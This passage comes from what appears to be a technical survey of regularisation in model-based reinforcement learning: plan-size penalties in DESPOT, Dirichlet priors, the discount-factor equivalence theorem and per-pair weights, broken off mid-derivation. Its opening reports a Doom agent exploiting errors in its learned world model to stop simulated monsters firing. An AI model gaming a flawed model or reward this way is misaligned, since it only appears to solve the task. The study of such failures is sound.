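Even a small policy can exploit errors in a learned model. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, trained an agent to dodge fireballs in a learned simulation of the video game Doom. Its policy was linear and had 1,088 parameters, while the network that predicted what would happen next had about 1.7 million. In early trials, the agent still learned to move in a way that stopped the simulated monsters from firing and extinguished fireballs as they formed. The policy received the model's internal memory as an input, which made such exploits easier to find.

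Ha and Schmidhuber made the model noisier instead of shrinking the policy further. A temperature setting controls how random its predictions are. The scores are the average number of steps survived, out of a maximum of 2,100:

| Temperature | Score in the learned model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
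| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the agent survived almost the whole episode in the model but did slightly worse in the real game than a random policy, which scored 210. An intermediate amount of noise worked best, as in the ε-greedy experiments. Exploitation only partly explains the low-temperature failure, because the imaginary monsters never fired at that setting whatever the agent did, so the agent had nothing to learn from. The real scores also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 556 at the best temperature.

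Recent results don't support a general rule that smaller policy networks are safer. In *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025), agents used a learned model while learning to copy an expert, and shrinking the policy network from its standard two layers of 1,024 units substantially hurt performance. *Scaling Offline RL via Efficient and Expressive Shortcut Models* (2025) reports that larger policy networks improved performance up to a plateau. Its methods have no learned transition model to exploit, so this finding is weaker evidence against the Lunar Lander result. Training in both papers also ties the policy to recorded behaviour, which may provide restraint that would otherwise have to come from a small network.

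Robot policies trained in learned models can also transfer to the real task. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) tested policies trained in seven such models on two simulated robot tasks. These policies succeeded more often than the supervised baseline policies, but less often than policies trained in the original simulator. *WoVR* (2026) reports that an earlier method of this kind, WMPO, raised success rates by 13.4 percentage points on a precise robot arm but by only 3.4 on a noisier one. The paper attributes the smaller gain to errors in the learned model. With 90 trials per robot, however, 3.4 points is only about three extra successes. These comparisons show that model errors still matter, but not that a smaller network would help, because neither varied policy size.

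A penalty can constrain a large policy without shrinking its network. *GUI-Libra* (2026) trained agents to operate software through its graphical interface, with a small penalty for moving away from a reference policy. The penalty hardly changed the training reward, but it made scores on recorded data much better predictors of success in live use. *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalised policies for depending heavily on the current state, and trained each agent on a sequence of 20 environments. With a weak penalty, agents adapted closely to each environment and did poorly when it changed. Stronger penalties made them more robust but reduced their reward, and no single strength was best. Neither study planned on a learned transition model, so both are relevant to planner overfitting only by analogy.

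### Penalising the size of a plan

Tree search offers a more exact measure of a policy's complexity. R-DESPOT, introduced in *DESPOT* (Somani, Ye and colleagues, 2013), plans for agents that can't observe the full state. It has a correct simulator but can't search every possible future, so it draws K random scenarios. Each scenario fixes a starting state and the outcome of every later chance event. The search tree contains all the actions but only the observations that occur in these scenarios. The scenarios act as a small data set, so a plan can overfit to them.

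A plan in this tree specifies an action for each sequence of observations that it covers, and hands over to a simple default policy everywhere else. Its size is the number of points at which it specifies an action of its own. The planner maximises

average return over the K scenarios − λ × size of the plan

The algorithm works backward from the ends of the tree. At each point, it keeps the default policy unless the gain from the best detailed continuation, weighted by the fraction of scenarios that reach that point, exceeds the continuation's penalty. With K = 500 scenarios, a penalty of λ = 0.01 per decision and no discounting, an extra decision must raise the return by more than 0.02 at a point that 250 scenarios reach, but by more than 1 at a point that only 5 reach. The plan is therefore simpler where fewer scenarios reach, even though λ is the same everywhere.

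In the longer version of *DESPOT*, Ye, Somani and colleagues (2016) derive the penalty from a union bound over plans. The penalty depends on the logarithm of the number of possible plans. That number grows exponentially with plan size, so the penalty grows in proportion to size. This penalty is far too large to use. For a problem with 5 actions, 30 observations, 500 scenarios, a search depth of 90, a discount factor of 0.95 and rewards between 0 and 1, it is at least 2.5 per decision, although no plan can be worth more than 20. In the experiments, Ye and colleagues instead chose λ using trial runs, and the best values were between 0 and 0.1.

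They show the overfitting in a small problem where an adventurer can drive along five cells towards a treasure. Each move has a 50% chance of wrecking the vehicle, which gives a reward of −10, so the best plan is to stay put. A noisy sensor reports the treasure's value at every step. With 2 possible values, about 250 of the 500 scenarios match each reading, and the unregularised planner always stayed put. With 50 possible values, only about 10 match, and in about half of the trials the planner drove on because its few scenarios made the trip look safer than it was. Its average return was −6.06. With the penalty, it stayed put and scored 0, the best possible result.

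The benefit on larger problems also depended on the number of possible observations. In a version of Pac-Man with 1,024 possible observations, the penalty raised the average score from 270 to 318. On Rock Sample, which has only three, the trial runs led to λ = 0, which means no penalty.

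## Priors on the transition model, and why a lower discount acts like one

A prior changes the estimated transition probabilities before planning starts, unlike the remedies discussed so far. But when every state-action pair has the same amount of data, the most common prior leads to exactly the same policy as a lower discount factor.

### Imaginary observations

The usual prior for transition probabilities is the Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over lists of probabilities. For one state-action pair, the density of a list p is proportional to

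Π p(s′)^(α(s′) − 1), with the product over all next states s′

where the designer chooses a positive number α(s′) for each next state. If the data contain count(s′) transitions to each s′, the probability of those data under p is proportional to Π p(s′)^count(s′). Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions, which adds their exponents. The result is another Dirichlet distribution, with α(s′) + count(s′) in place of α(s′), so each α(s′) acts like a number of imaginary observations.

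The average of the updated distribution is the posterior mean. With n real observations of the pair and α₀ imaginary ones in total, it is

T̄(s′) = ( count(s′) + α(s′) ) / ( n + α₀ )

Splitting this fraction in two, then multiplying and dividing one part by n and the other by α₀, gives

T̄(s′) = (1 − ε) × count(s′)/n + ε × α(s′)/α₀, with ε = α₀ / (n + α₀)

The posterior mean is a weighted average of the observed frequency and the prior mean, and the weight on the prior falls as real observations accumulate.

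*Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) describes α(s′) = 1 for every next state as a common choice when nothing is known about the environment. With little data, this uniform prior strongly affects the estimates. Suppose that a problem has 10 states and that the data contain four transitions from one state-action pair, three to state A and one to state B. The prior adds ten imaginary observations to these four real ones, so ε is 0.71. The estimated probability of A drops from 0.75 to 0.29 and that of B from 0.25 to 0.14, while the eight states never observed as next states get 0.07 each, or 57% in total. With α(s′) = 0.1, the estimates are 0.62 for A, 0.22 for B and 0.02 for each of the other states.

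The earlier example with ten risky actions shows how this affects planner overfitting. The planner preferred a risky action to the safe one only if its estimated probability of success was above 0.61, and the true probability was 0.5. In the table, half of the imaginary observations are successes and half are failures.

| Imaginary observations per action | Estimate after 4 successes in 4 | Estimate after 3 in 4 | Data sets in which the planner takes a risky action |
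|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 98% |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 98% |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 48% |
| 20 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0% |

All the risky actions have the same number of tries, so the prior changes how the best-looking one compares with the safe action, but not which one looks best. Unlike a low planning discount factor, the prior loses its influence as data arrive. With 20 imaginary observations, after four tries of an action with a 90% chance of success, the planner rejects it, but after 20 tries it accepts the action in about 99% of data sets.

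In a single decision like this one, picking the action with the highest posterior mean creates no bias if the true probabilities vary in the way the prior describes, because the posterior mean is then right on average for any given data. For example, if success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, actions that succeed in four tries out of four have an average true probability of 5/6, which is also the estimate with two imaginary observations. Two imaginary observations were too few in the table because all ten actions had a true probability of 0.5, so the true probabilities varied far less than that prior implied.

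### What the posterior mean leaves out

Planning on the posterior mean is still certainty-equivalence planning, so it ignores how many observations support each estimate. *Offline Bayesian Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification and Posterior Value Optimisation* (2024) points out that several environments could have generated the same limited data. The posterior gives each of these environments a probability, but taking its mean replaces them with a single model.

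That single model also represents lack of knowledge as randomness in the environment. *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (2023) notes that the posterior mean model can have random transitions even if every candidate environment is deterministic. Suppose a door is either always locked or always unlocked, with equal probability, and opening it earns a reward of 1. An agent can push the door or leave for a certain reward of 0.7. In the posterior mean model, every push has a fresh 50% chance of success, so with a discount factor of 0.9, pushing until the door opens appears to be worth 0.91. In reality, a locked door stays locked, so this plan is worth 0.5 on average, less than the 0.7 for leaving.

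*Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* assumes that different states have independent transition probabilities and that the agent never visits a state twice in an episode. Under these two assumptions, a policy's value on the mean model equals its average value over the posterior. *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023) observes that separate Dirichlet priors for each state-action pair satisfy the first assumption. The door example violates the second, because the agent keeps returning to the same door. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reviews approximations by Mannor and colleagues for the average and spread of a policy's value under a Dirichlet posterior. Planning on the mean model uses neither approximation.

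The best plan for the door, worth 0.815, is to push once and leave if it stays shut. To find it, the planner must account for what a failed push reveals about the door. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) distinguishes such planning, which includes the value of learning, from planning with a frozen average model.

### The equivalence theorem

The weight ε in the posterior mean also links priors to the discount factor. In 2021, Rathnam and colleagues proved the link for a uniform distribution over next states. Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Discount Regularization*, extended it to any distribution w that is the same for every state-action pair. In a problem with finitely many states and no fixed end, these two planners have the same optimal policy:

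- one uses the transition model T̂ and the discount factor (1 − ε)γ;
- the other uses the mixed model (1 − ε)T̂ + εw and the discount factor γ.

The proof starts from the Bellman equation of the mixed model, where V(s′) is the optimal value of the next state:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ [ (1 − ε) T̂(s, a, s′) + ε w(s′) ] V(s′)

Separating the two parts of the sum gives

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + (1 − ε)γ Σ T̂(s, a, s′) V(s′) + c, with c = γε Σ w(s′) V(s′)

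Neither w(s′) nor V(s′) depends on the current state or action, so c is the same for every state-action pair. Adding c to the reward at every step raises the value of every policy in every state by c/(1 − (1 − ε)γ), so it cannot change which action is best. Without c, the equation is the Bellman equation for T̂ with discount factor (1 − ε)γ, which completes the proof.

The machine example illustrates the constant's effect when the true breakdown probability is 0.2, the discount factor γ is 0.9 and ε = 1/9, so that (1 − ε)γ is 0.8. If w makes "working" and "broken" equally likely, a broken machine in the mixed model starts working again with probability 1/18 per step, and a machine run gently breaks down with the same probability.

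| | T̂ with discount factor 0.8 | Mixed model with discount factor 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Working, run hard | 2.78 | 4.17 |
| Working, run gently once and then hard | 2.72 | 4.11 |
| Broken | 0 | 1.39 |

Every value in the right-hand column is 1.39 higher, and both planners run the machine hard. If w always led to the broken state, c would be zero and the values would match too. This case is the starting point for interpreting a lower discount factor as worst-case planning.

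The theorem also explains how a short horizon regularises. Mixing in a shared distribution multiplies every difference between two actions' next-state probabilities by 1 − ε. A planner with a lower discount factor therefore chooses as if its actions had more similar consequences than they do in the estimated model. Rathnam and colleagues proved a matching result in 2024 for agents that learn values without a transition model. For these agents, lowering the discount factor has the same effect on the policy as averaging the value of every next state with a constant.

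For a uniform Dirichlet prior, setting ε = α₀/(n + α₀) equal to 1 − γ_plan/γ_eval gives the equivalent number of imaginary observations:

α₀ = n (γ_eval − γ_plan) / γ_plan

With 20 observations per pair and an evaluation discount factor of 0.99, planning at 0.9 is like adding 2 imaginary observations to each pair, and planning at 0.5 is like adding about 20. When Rathnam and colleagues gave every pair in the random 10-state problems the same amount of data, the two methods produced identical losses at every strength. Because the formula includes n, pairs with more data get a stronger implied prior, which causes problems when data are uneven.

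### When the two methods come apart

The condition that w and ε are the same for every pair matters, because a prior on only some pairs can correct a plan that a shorter horizon cannot. With the log of ten hard steps, one of which ended in a breakdown, no shorter horizon could stop the planner from running the machine hard. But if the operator already knows how gentle running and broken machines behave, the prior can add one imaginary breakdown and one imaginary success to the hard steps alone. The estimated breakdown probability becomes 2/12, or 0.17. Hard running is then worth 4 on the new model, and the planner correctly chooses gentle running, which is worth 5.

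If the data instead contained ten observations of every pair, and the prior added the same two imaginary ones to each, the theorem would apply with ε = 1/6. The prior would then be equivalent to a planning discount factor of 0.75, and the planner would run the machine hard again. The prior helped in the other case because it changed only the uncertain estimate.

States in which a task ends need the same care. The designer usually knows that an ended task stays ended and would not mix anything into those states, but then c no longer applies everywhere. With the true breakdown probability and ε = 1/9, keeping broken machines permanently broken gives gentle running a value of 3.33 and hard running 3.23, so the planner now runs the machine gently. The planner with a discount factor of 0.8 still runs it hard.

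Operations researchers have long used the equivalence in reverse, to make planning faster. *Bounds and Transformations for Discounted Finite Markov Decision Chains* describes a transformation that subtracts the smallest entry in each column of the transition matrix from the whole column. Suppose every action leads to each of 10 states with a probability of at least 0.05. Subtracting 0.05 from every entry removes half the probability, and the planner can rescale the rest and solve the problem with a discount factor of 0.495 instead of 0.99. The policy does not change, because the subtraction removes a component that all the transition distributions already shared, whereas regularisation adds one. *Generalized Value Bounds and Column Reduction in Finite Markov Decision Problems* found that this tightens the bounds on the values during the calculation but does not make them converge faster in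 the long run.

### Three methods as weighted averages

Rathnam and colleagues (2021) write a lower discount factor, a uniform prior and ε-greedy planning in the same form. Each method keeps the full discount factor and replaces the estimated transition matrix T̂ with (1 − ε)T̂ + εM, where only M differs between methods.

| Method | What M contains | Where it should work best |
|---|---|---|
| Lower discount factor | zeros, as if the task might end at any step | rewards of different sizes at different distances |
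| Uniform prior | equal probabilities for all states | states with many connections between them |
| ε-greedy planning | the average of T̂ over all actions in the current state | environments with catastrophic outcomes |

The ε-greedy entry assumes that rewards depend only on the state, so a random action affects only the next state. Its M differs from state to state, so the theorem does not cover it. The extra term in the Bellman equation is larger in states where a random action does little harm, so a planner can't drop it. This term made the road more attractive than the bridge in the earlier example.

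Rathnam and colleagues tested the predictions on Cliff Walk, a densely connected grid, and a line of cells with a reward of about 0.1 at one end and 1 at the other. For each environment and way of collecting data, they averaged the loss over 5,000 data sets. All three predictions held when the data came from random actions, though less clearly on the grid. As more of the data came from the optimal policy, the pattern changed, and no form of regularisation still helped on the line of cells.

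The predictions about the lower discount factor and the uniform prior are hard to reconcile with the theorem. With equal data for every pair, the two methods lead to the same policy in every environment, so neither method can suit an environment better than the other method does. Any difference between them in the tests must come from the trajectories visiting some pairs more often than others, so the explanation in terms of connections and distances can't be complete.

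The comparison between ε-greedy planning and a uniform prior has better evidence. In 2023, Rathnam and colleagues tested both on a loop of ten states, with one action that mostly stays put and another that mostly leaves. They varied how random the leaving was and how similar the two actions were. The method whose M was closest to the true transitions had the lowest loss. A uniform M is close when leaving can take the agent to any state, and an M that averages over actions is close when the actions have similar effects.

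### Informed priors and River Swim

If a good M resembles the true environment, a designer who knows something about that environment should be able to choose a better prior than the uniform one. Rathnam and colleagues tested this on River Swim, a standard problem with six states in a row. Swimming left always succeeds and leads to a small reward at one end. Swimming right, against the current, often fails but can lead to a much larger reward at the other end.

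A uniform prior describes a river poorly, because it allows the swimmer to jump from any state to any other and gives both actions the same consequences. The researchers' "left/right" prior instead assumed that one action always moves the swimmer one state left and the other always moves it one state right. This prior led to a lower loss than either the uniform prior or a lower discount factor.

This result is less impressive because a planner using the left/right prior alone would find the optimal policy, which is to swim right. The prior is wrong about the current, since it assumes that swimming right never fails, but this error favours swimming right. The experiment therefore shows that good knowledge can replace data, but not how a prior performs when its errors favour the wrong action.

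River Swim also shows why the most accurate model need not give the best policy. Rathnam and colleagues explain that overestimating the chance of moving right still leads to the correct choice, while a smaller underestimate could make the planner turn back. In their 2021 experiments, methods with more accurate transition estimates did not consistently have lower losses.

### What a wrong prior costs

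Suppose the designer of the left/right prior had mixed up the two actions. A planner that relied fully on the prior would try to swim right by choosing the action that moves left, and end up with the small reward. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the extreme case, a strong prior that favours environments opposed to the true one. The loss can then reach its maximum, the reward range divided by 1 − γ.

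Real data reduce the damage at a predictable rate. *EUBRL* (2025) splits the error of the posterior mean into two parts:

T̄ − T = n/(n + α₀) × (observed frequency − T) + α₀/(n + α₀) × (prior mean − T)

If a prior worth 10 observations puts a probability at 0 when it is really 0.5, it contributes an error of 0.25 after 10 real observations, 0.05 after 90 and 0.005 after 990. Sampling error shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n. The two are about equal after 100 observations, and beyond that sampling error is larger, even with a prior this wrong.

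With very little data, a prior can be quite inaccurate and still improve the estimates. Let b be the difference between the prior mean and the true probability p. Without a prior, the expected squared error is p(1 − p)/n. With one, it is (1 − ε)² p(1 − p)/n + ε²b². The prior lowers the error if

b² < p(1 − p) × (2/α₀ + 1/n)

For p = 0.5, with four real observations and ten imaginary ones, a prior mean that is wrong by up to 0.34 (anything between 0.16 and 0.84) is still better than no prior. A prior that is too confident is more dangerous than one that is slightly off, because the permitted error shrinks as α₀ grows. The permitted error is also much smaller when p is close to 0 or 1, because the observed frequency is already accurate there. If an action always has the same result, the observed frequency is exact after one observation, and any prior with a different mean makes the estimate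 worse.

### Priors learned from other tasks

A designer without expert knowledge may have data from similar tasks, which can supply a prior. *POMRL* combines the average model from earlier tasks with data from the current one, and its estimate has the same form as a Dirichlet posterior mean with that average as the prior mean. After t tasks, the prior has the weight of t/((t + 1)σ²) imaginary observations, where σ measures how much the tasks differ. In the paper's main experiment, where σ = 0.01, this weight reaches about 9,400 observations by the fifteenth task, compared with five real observations per state-action pair.

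Neural-network models have no counts to add to, but training can start from a network trained on a related task. *Transferable Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Implicit Causal Graph Modeling* (2026) trained a model on one task and used its parameters to initialise the model for another task in the same family, which gave better overall performance than training from scratch. However, the second model kept training during the new task, so the result is little evidence of how well this works with a small, fixed data set. Fine-tuning also has no explicit α₀, so a designer can't easily tell how many real observations would outweigh a misleading source task.

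## Uneven data: when one global setting regularises the wrong places

When data are uneven, the prior implied by a lower discount factor is strongest for the state-action pairs that need it least. This matters in fields such as mobile health, medicine and education, where records seldom cover all situations and decisions equally. Rathnam and colleagues note that people in these fields often plan with a reduced or zero discount factor, particularly when data are scarce.

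### The prior implied by a lower discount factor

For a pair with n real observations, the equivalence theorem gives an implied prior worth this many imaginary ones:

α₀ = n (γ_eval − γ_plan) / γ_plan

With an evaluation discount factor of 0.99 and a planning discount factor of 0.9, the implied prior adds one imaginary observation for every ten real ones. The table compares this with a fixed prior of 5 imaginary observations for every state-action pair.

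| Real observations | Implied imaginary observations | Weight on the implied prior | Weight on a fixed prior of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 9% | 5% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 9% | 50% |

The lower discount factor shrinks both estimates by the same 9%, although the sampling error with 5 observations is about 4.5 times as large as with 100. The fixed prior hardly changes the estimate based on 100 observations but pulls the one based on 5 halfway to the prior mean.

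Adding an eleventh risky action to the earlier example shows how this can lead to a bad choice. As before, the safe action gives 0.6 immediately, and each of the ten original risky actions gives 1 after one step with probability 0.5 and has been tried four times. The new action gives the same reward with probability 0.8 and has succeeded in 80 of 100 tries. It is worth 0.79, more than any other action. In 48% of data sets, however, at least one of the ten original risky actions has succeeded in all four tries.

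| Planner | Choice if a little-tried action has a perfect record | Choice otherwise | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99, no prior | little-tried action | eleventh action | 0.65 |
| Discount factor 0.7, no prior | little-tried action | safe action | 0.55 |
| Discount factor 0.5, no prior | safe action | safe action | 0.60 |
| Discount factor 0.99, fixed prior of 10 | eleventh action | eleventh action | 0.79 |

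Every risky payoff arrives after one step, so a lower discount factor scales them all equally and can't change which risky action looks best. No lower planning discount factor does better here than the full one. A discount factor of 0.7 implies a prior of 41 imaginary observations for the eleventh action and 1.7 for each of the others, so the planner rejects the action it has good evidence for and still accepts one that did well by luck in four tries.

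The fixed prior, which adds equal numbers of imaginary successes and failures, always leads to the best action, and so would any prior strength between 3 and about 180. The example favours this prior because the prior's mean of 0.5 is exactly right for the rarely tried actions. If one of those actions were excellent, the prior would delay its discovery.

### A separate weight for each state-action pair

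Someone still has to choose the strength of a fixed prior. In 2023, Rathnam and colleagues derived a formula that sets this strength separately for each state-action pair to minimise the expected squared error of the estimated transition probabilities.

Let p(s′) be the true probability of each next state for one pair, and let the regularised estimate put a weight of ε on the uniform distribution and 1 − ε on the observed frequencies. For a single next state, the expected squared error is the one given earlier for a probability with a prior, here with a prior mean of 1/|S|. Summing it over all next states gives

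expected squared error = (1 − ε)² A/n + ε² B

where A = Σ p(s′)(1 − p(s′)) and B = Σ (1/|S| − p(s′))². A measures how random the outcome is, and B measures how far the true distribution is from uniform. The error is lowest where its derivative with respect to ε is zero, which means (1 − ε)A/n = εB. Solving for ε gives

ε* = K / (n + K), with K = A/B

This is the weight of a Dirichlet prior worth K imaginary observations. K depends on the pair's true transition distribution but not on n, so the weight falls as data accumulate.

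If a problem has 10 states and a state-action pair leads to five of them, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, then A is 0.72, B is 0.18 and K is 4. The best weight is 4/9, or 44%, after 5 observations and 4/54, or 7%, after 50. The next table shows the expected squared error for these and other weights. The brackets give the planning discount factor that implies each weight.

| Weight on the uniform distribution | Error after 5 observations | Error after 50 observations |
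|---|---|---|
| 0% (planning discount factor 0.99) | 0.144 | 0.0144 |
| 9% (planning discount factor 0.9) | 0.120 | 0.0134 |
| 44% (planning discount factor 0.55) | 0.080 | 0.0400 |
| ε* for each pair | 0.080 | 0.0133 |

A planning discount factor of 0.9 is nearly ideal for the pair with 50 observations but removes little of the error for the pair with 5. A discount factor of 0.55 suits the pair with 5 observations but almost triples the error for the pair with 50. Any single discount factor is therefore a compromise for a data set that contains both pairs.

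K also varies between state-action pairs. If an action leads to one state 90% of the time and to another 10% of the time, K is only 0.25, because the observed frequencies become accurate with little data and the uniform distribution is far from the true one. If the outcome is certain, K is zero and the formula applies no regularisation. If all next states are equally likely, B is zero, and Rathnam and colleagues set the weight to 1. They also derived a version for ε-greedy planning, in which the best weight depends on how much data there is on the state's other actions.

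Giving each state-action pair its own weight on the uniform distribution differs from giving it its own discount factor. The equivalence theorem requires regularisation to add the same constant to the value of every pair, which it does not do when the weights differ. Suppose that every next state is worth 10. Moving 44% of one pair's transition probability to the uniform distribution leaves the expected value of its next state at 10, but cutting the discount factor by 44% for that pair alone has the effect of reducing this value to 5.6. The lower discount factor would make the agent avoid the pair merely because the data contain few observations of it. Pessimistic methods do this deliberately, whereas the pair-specific prior can raise a value as well as lower it.

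*AdaGamma* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) also varies the discount factor between states, using a neural network to choose a value between 0.900 and 0.999 for each one, in agents that learn values without a transition model. Training the network to reduce the error in one-step value predictions produced almost the same discount factor everywhere, with a standard deviation of 0.0014 across states. The network could reduce this error by giving uncertain future values less weight. Training it instead to match rewards over several steps, computed with a separate discount factor, raised the standard deviation to 0.022. With the learning algorithm SAC, the average reward on a simulated humanoid rose from 5,371 with a fixed discount factor to 6,908, but on a navigation task the gain was smaller than the variation between runs. These agents kept collecting data as they learned, so the results don't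 show whether the method would help with a small, fixed data set.

### Estimating the weight from the same scarce data

The formula for ε* contains the true transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't know. The simplest substitute is the observed frequencies, but they fail for pairs with little data, where regularisation matters most. If a pair has been observed only once, one next state has an observed frequency of 1 and the rest have 0. The pair looks deterministic, so A is zero and the formula applies no shrinkage.

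The problem fades slowly because small samples make outcomes look less varied than they are. Suppose the pair in the example is observed five times and leads to three different states, two of them twice and the third once. The observed frequencies then give K = 2.5 and a weight of 33%, but the best weight is 44%.

Rathnam and colleagues therefore used a second method in their main experiments. It starts from the Dirichlet posterior for the pair and works as follows:

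1. Draw many possible transition distributions from the posterior.
2. For each candidate ε, calculate the expected squared error as if each drawn distribution were the true one.
3. Keep the ε with the lowest average error.

A state-action pair with one observation no longer looks deterministic, because most distributions in the posterior allow for several outcomes. If the prior consists of one imaginary observation of each of 10 next states, the method gives the prior a weight of 91% for that pair.

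The designer must still choose a starting prior, although Rathnam and colleagues present the absence of parameter tuning as one of the method's main advantages. For a state-action pair with a single observation, the formula gives the prior a weight of exactly α₀/(1 + α₀), the same weight it would have had without the method. If that prior had contained 0.1 imaginary observations of each next state instead of 1, the weight would be 50%. With the five observations above, starting from one imaginary observation of each state gives a weight of 66%, which is further from the best weight than the zero weight implied by using the observed frequencies alone. The choice of prior matters less as data accumulate, but the method is meant for the pairs with the least data.

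### Tests on three small environments

Rathnam and colleagues (2024) compared a lower discount factor, a fixed uniform prior and the pair-specific weight in three environments. The 10-State Random Chain is the set of random problems that Jiang and colleagues introduced. River Swim is the row of six states in which swimming against the current leads to the larger reward. GridWorld is a 4 × 4 grid with one high-reward cell, where the chance that a move goes as intended differs from cell to cell.

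For each environment, the researchers generated 5,000 data sets by drawing states and actions uniformly at random. They gave the planner the true rewards and averaged the planning loss over states. They tested the two global methods at strengths from no regularisation to the maximum. The pair-specific method has no adjustable strength, so it produced a single loss per environment.

On the Random Chain and River Swim, the fixed prior generally had a lower loss than the lower discount factor across the range of regularisation strengths. On GridWorld, the two were similar. The pair-specific weight did better than the lower discount factor, and either came close to the fixed prior or beat it. Calculating the weight from the true transition probabilities, instead of estimating it from the data, reduced the loss further.

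The 2023 version of the experiment used an environment called Loop instead of GridWorld. Loop consists of two loops of states that share a starting point, and a random action replaces the agent's chosen one half of the time. In this version of the experiment, the fixed prior did better than the lower discount factor in all three environments.

The choice of method and strength affected the loss much more on some problems than on others. On River Swim, losses ranged from roughly 6 to 30. On the Random Chain, they all lay between about 2.4 and 2.9, while the policies in the earlier experiments on such problems were worth 70 or more. On GridWorld, they stayed between about 36.5 and 38.5, and losses that high at every strength suggest that the data were too scarce for any of the methods to find a good policy.

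These data sets were also only mildly uneven, because the counts differed only by chance. If pairs average five observations, about one pair in 150 will have none and about one in 30 will have at least ten. A fixed prior helps even here, which supports the argument about implied priors. But the experiment does not show how the methods compare on data like hospital records, where some treatments may be hundreds of times as common as others.

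Rathnam and colleagues compared the pair-specific method with global settings chosen in advance. They argue that scarce data leave too little to hold out for cross-validation, but they didn't include cross-validation in the comparison. It had worked well for Jiang and colleagues on the same kind of random problems.

### A cancer simulator and a continuous river

The largest test used a simulator of low-grade glioma, a type of brain tumour, under treatment with the chemotherapy drug TMZ. Its developers had fitted it to patient measurements. The state consists of the amounts of three kinds of tumour tissue and the concentration of the drug. Rathnam and colleagues divided each of these four variables into quartiles, which gives 256 states. Every month, the agent decides whether to give the drug. Its reward is the reduction in tumour size, minus a penalty for giving the drug.

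The recorded treatments were chosen at random with a fixed probability. The researchers varied this probability, the size of the penalty, the randomness of the tumour's development and the noise in the starting state. Across these variations, the lower discount factor and the fixed uniform prior performed about equally well. A disease is unlikely to pass through all 256 states equally often, so this result suggests that the implied prior need not always cause trouble when data are uneven.

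The strength of regularisation mattered more than the choice between the two. In the plotted case, losses ranged from roughly 240 to 300, and badly chosen strengths caused the high ones. The pair-specific method came close to the lowest loss without a search for the right strength. Its main advantage in this simulator is therefore that it saves tuning, which is useful when a clinic can't test several policies on patients to find a strength that works.

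A continuous version of River Swim tested whether the idea works where an agent can't count transitions. The state is a position between 0 and 1. For each action, the planner predicts the next position by kernel regression, a weighted average of the next positions recorded near the current one, with closer records counting more. It then gives some weight to a fixed distribution over positions. The best weight is approximately

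ε* = se² / [ (m − prediction)² + se² ]

where m is the mean of the fixed distribution and se is the standard error of the prediction, which is large where there are few records nearby. If the prediction is 0.8 and m is 0.5, a standard error of 0.05 gives a weight of 3%, and a standard error of 0.3 gives 50%.

The planner used these weights to average the value of the predicted position with the average value over all positions. Its loss was lower than with any single weight for all positions and actions, including a weight of zero. However, the fixed distribution was uniform, and the environment itself moves the swimmer to a uniformly random position half of the time when swimming upstream and a quarter of the time when drifting downstream. The regularisation therefore pulled the model towards a distribution that was already partly correct. Rathnam and colleagues warn that performance depends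 on such a match, and they tested only this one continuous environment.

### An inconclusive test on uneven data

The one experiment that deliberately made data strongly uneven didn't confirm the theory. In 2021, Rathnam and colleagues predicted that a Dirichlet prior would do best on uneven data, because its weight varies between state-action pairs. They expected ε-greedy planning to come second, because what it mixes in varies between states, and a lower discount factor to come last.

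They tested this on the grid, Cliff Walk and the line of cells with a reward at each end, again with 5,000 data sets for each setting. They made the data uneven either by taking a growing share of the recorded actions from the optimal policy or by starting every trajectory in a restricted area, such as a single state of the grid or the cell next to one of the two rewards. The predicted order did not clearly appear. The starting state and the number and length of the trajectories had little effect on how the methods ranked. They concluded that they would need further experiments to isolate the effect of uneven data.

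Both ways of making data uneven also change which parts of the environment the data describe. Data from the optimal policy contain few examples of bad actions but many examples of the states a good agent visits, so a planner may need less regularisation even though the counts are more uneven.

The treatment of missing state-action pairs may have obscured the effect further. The researchers gave each missing pair a reward of 0.5 and equal probabilities for all next states. Moves on Cliff Walk have negative rewards, so an action missing from the data looked better than any real move. Less random data leave more of these gaps. Some of the measured loss may therefore come from this optimistic default, regardless of the regularisation method.

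In the same experiments, more accurate transition probabilities did not reliably go with a lower loss. This is a problem for the pair-specific weight, which minimises the squared error of those probabilities. The equivalence theorem suggests one reason. With equal data for every pair, mixing in a uniform distribution produces the same policy as mixing in a distribution that always leads to one particular state, although the second usually makes the model far less accurate. The squared error also counts every pair equally, while a policy may depend on only a few. Rathnam and colleagues accept that low error doesn't guarantee a good policy, but defend minimising it as a reasonable step towards one. Their later results on River Swim support that, but only for small environments.

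### The same effect without a transition model

Many agents never estimate transition probabilities. In temporal-difference learning, the agent stores a value V(s) for each state and adjusts it after each recorded transition from s to s′ with reward r. With a planning discount factor, the adjustment is

change in V(s) = α [ r + γ_plan V(s′) − V(s) ]

where α here is the learning rate. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* proves that this is the same as learning with the full discount factor plus a penalty on large values. To see why, take a factor of γ_plan/γ_eval out of the bracket and split the last term in two:

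change in V(s) = α′ [ (γ_eval/γ_plan) r + γ_eval V(s′) − V(s) − ((γ_eval − γ_plan)/γ_plan) V(s) ]

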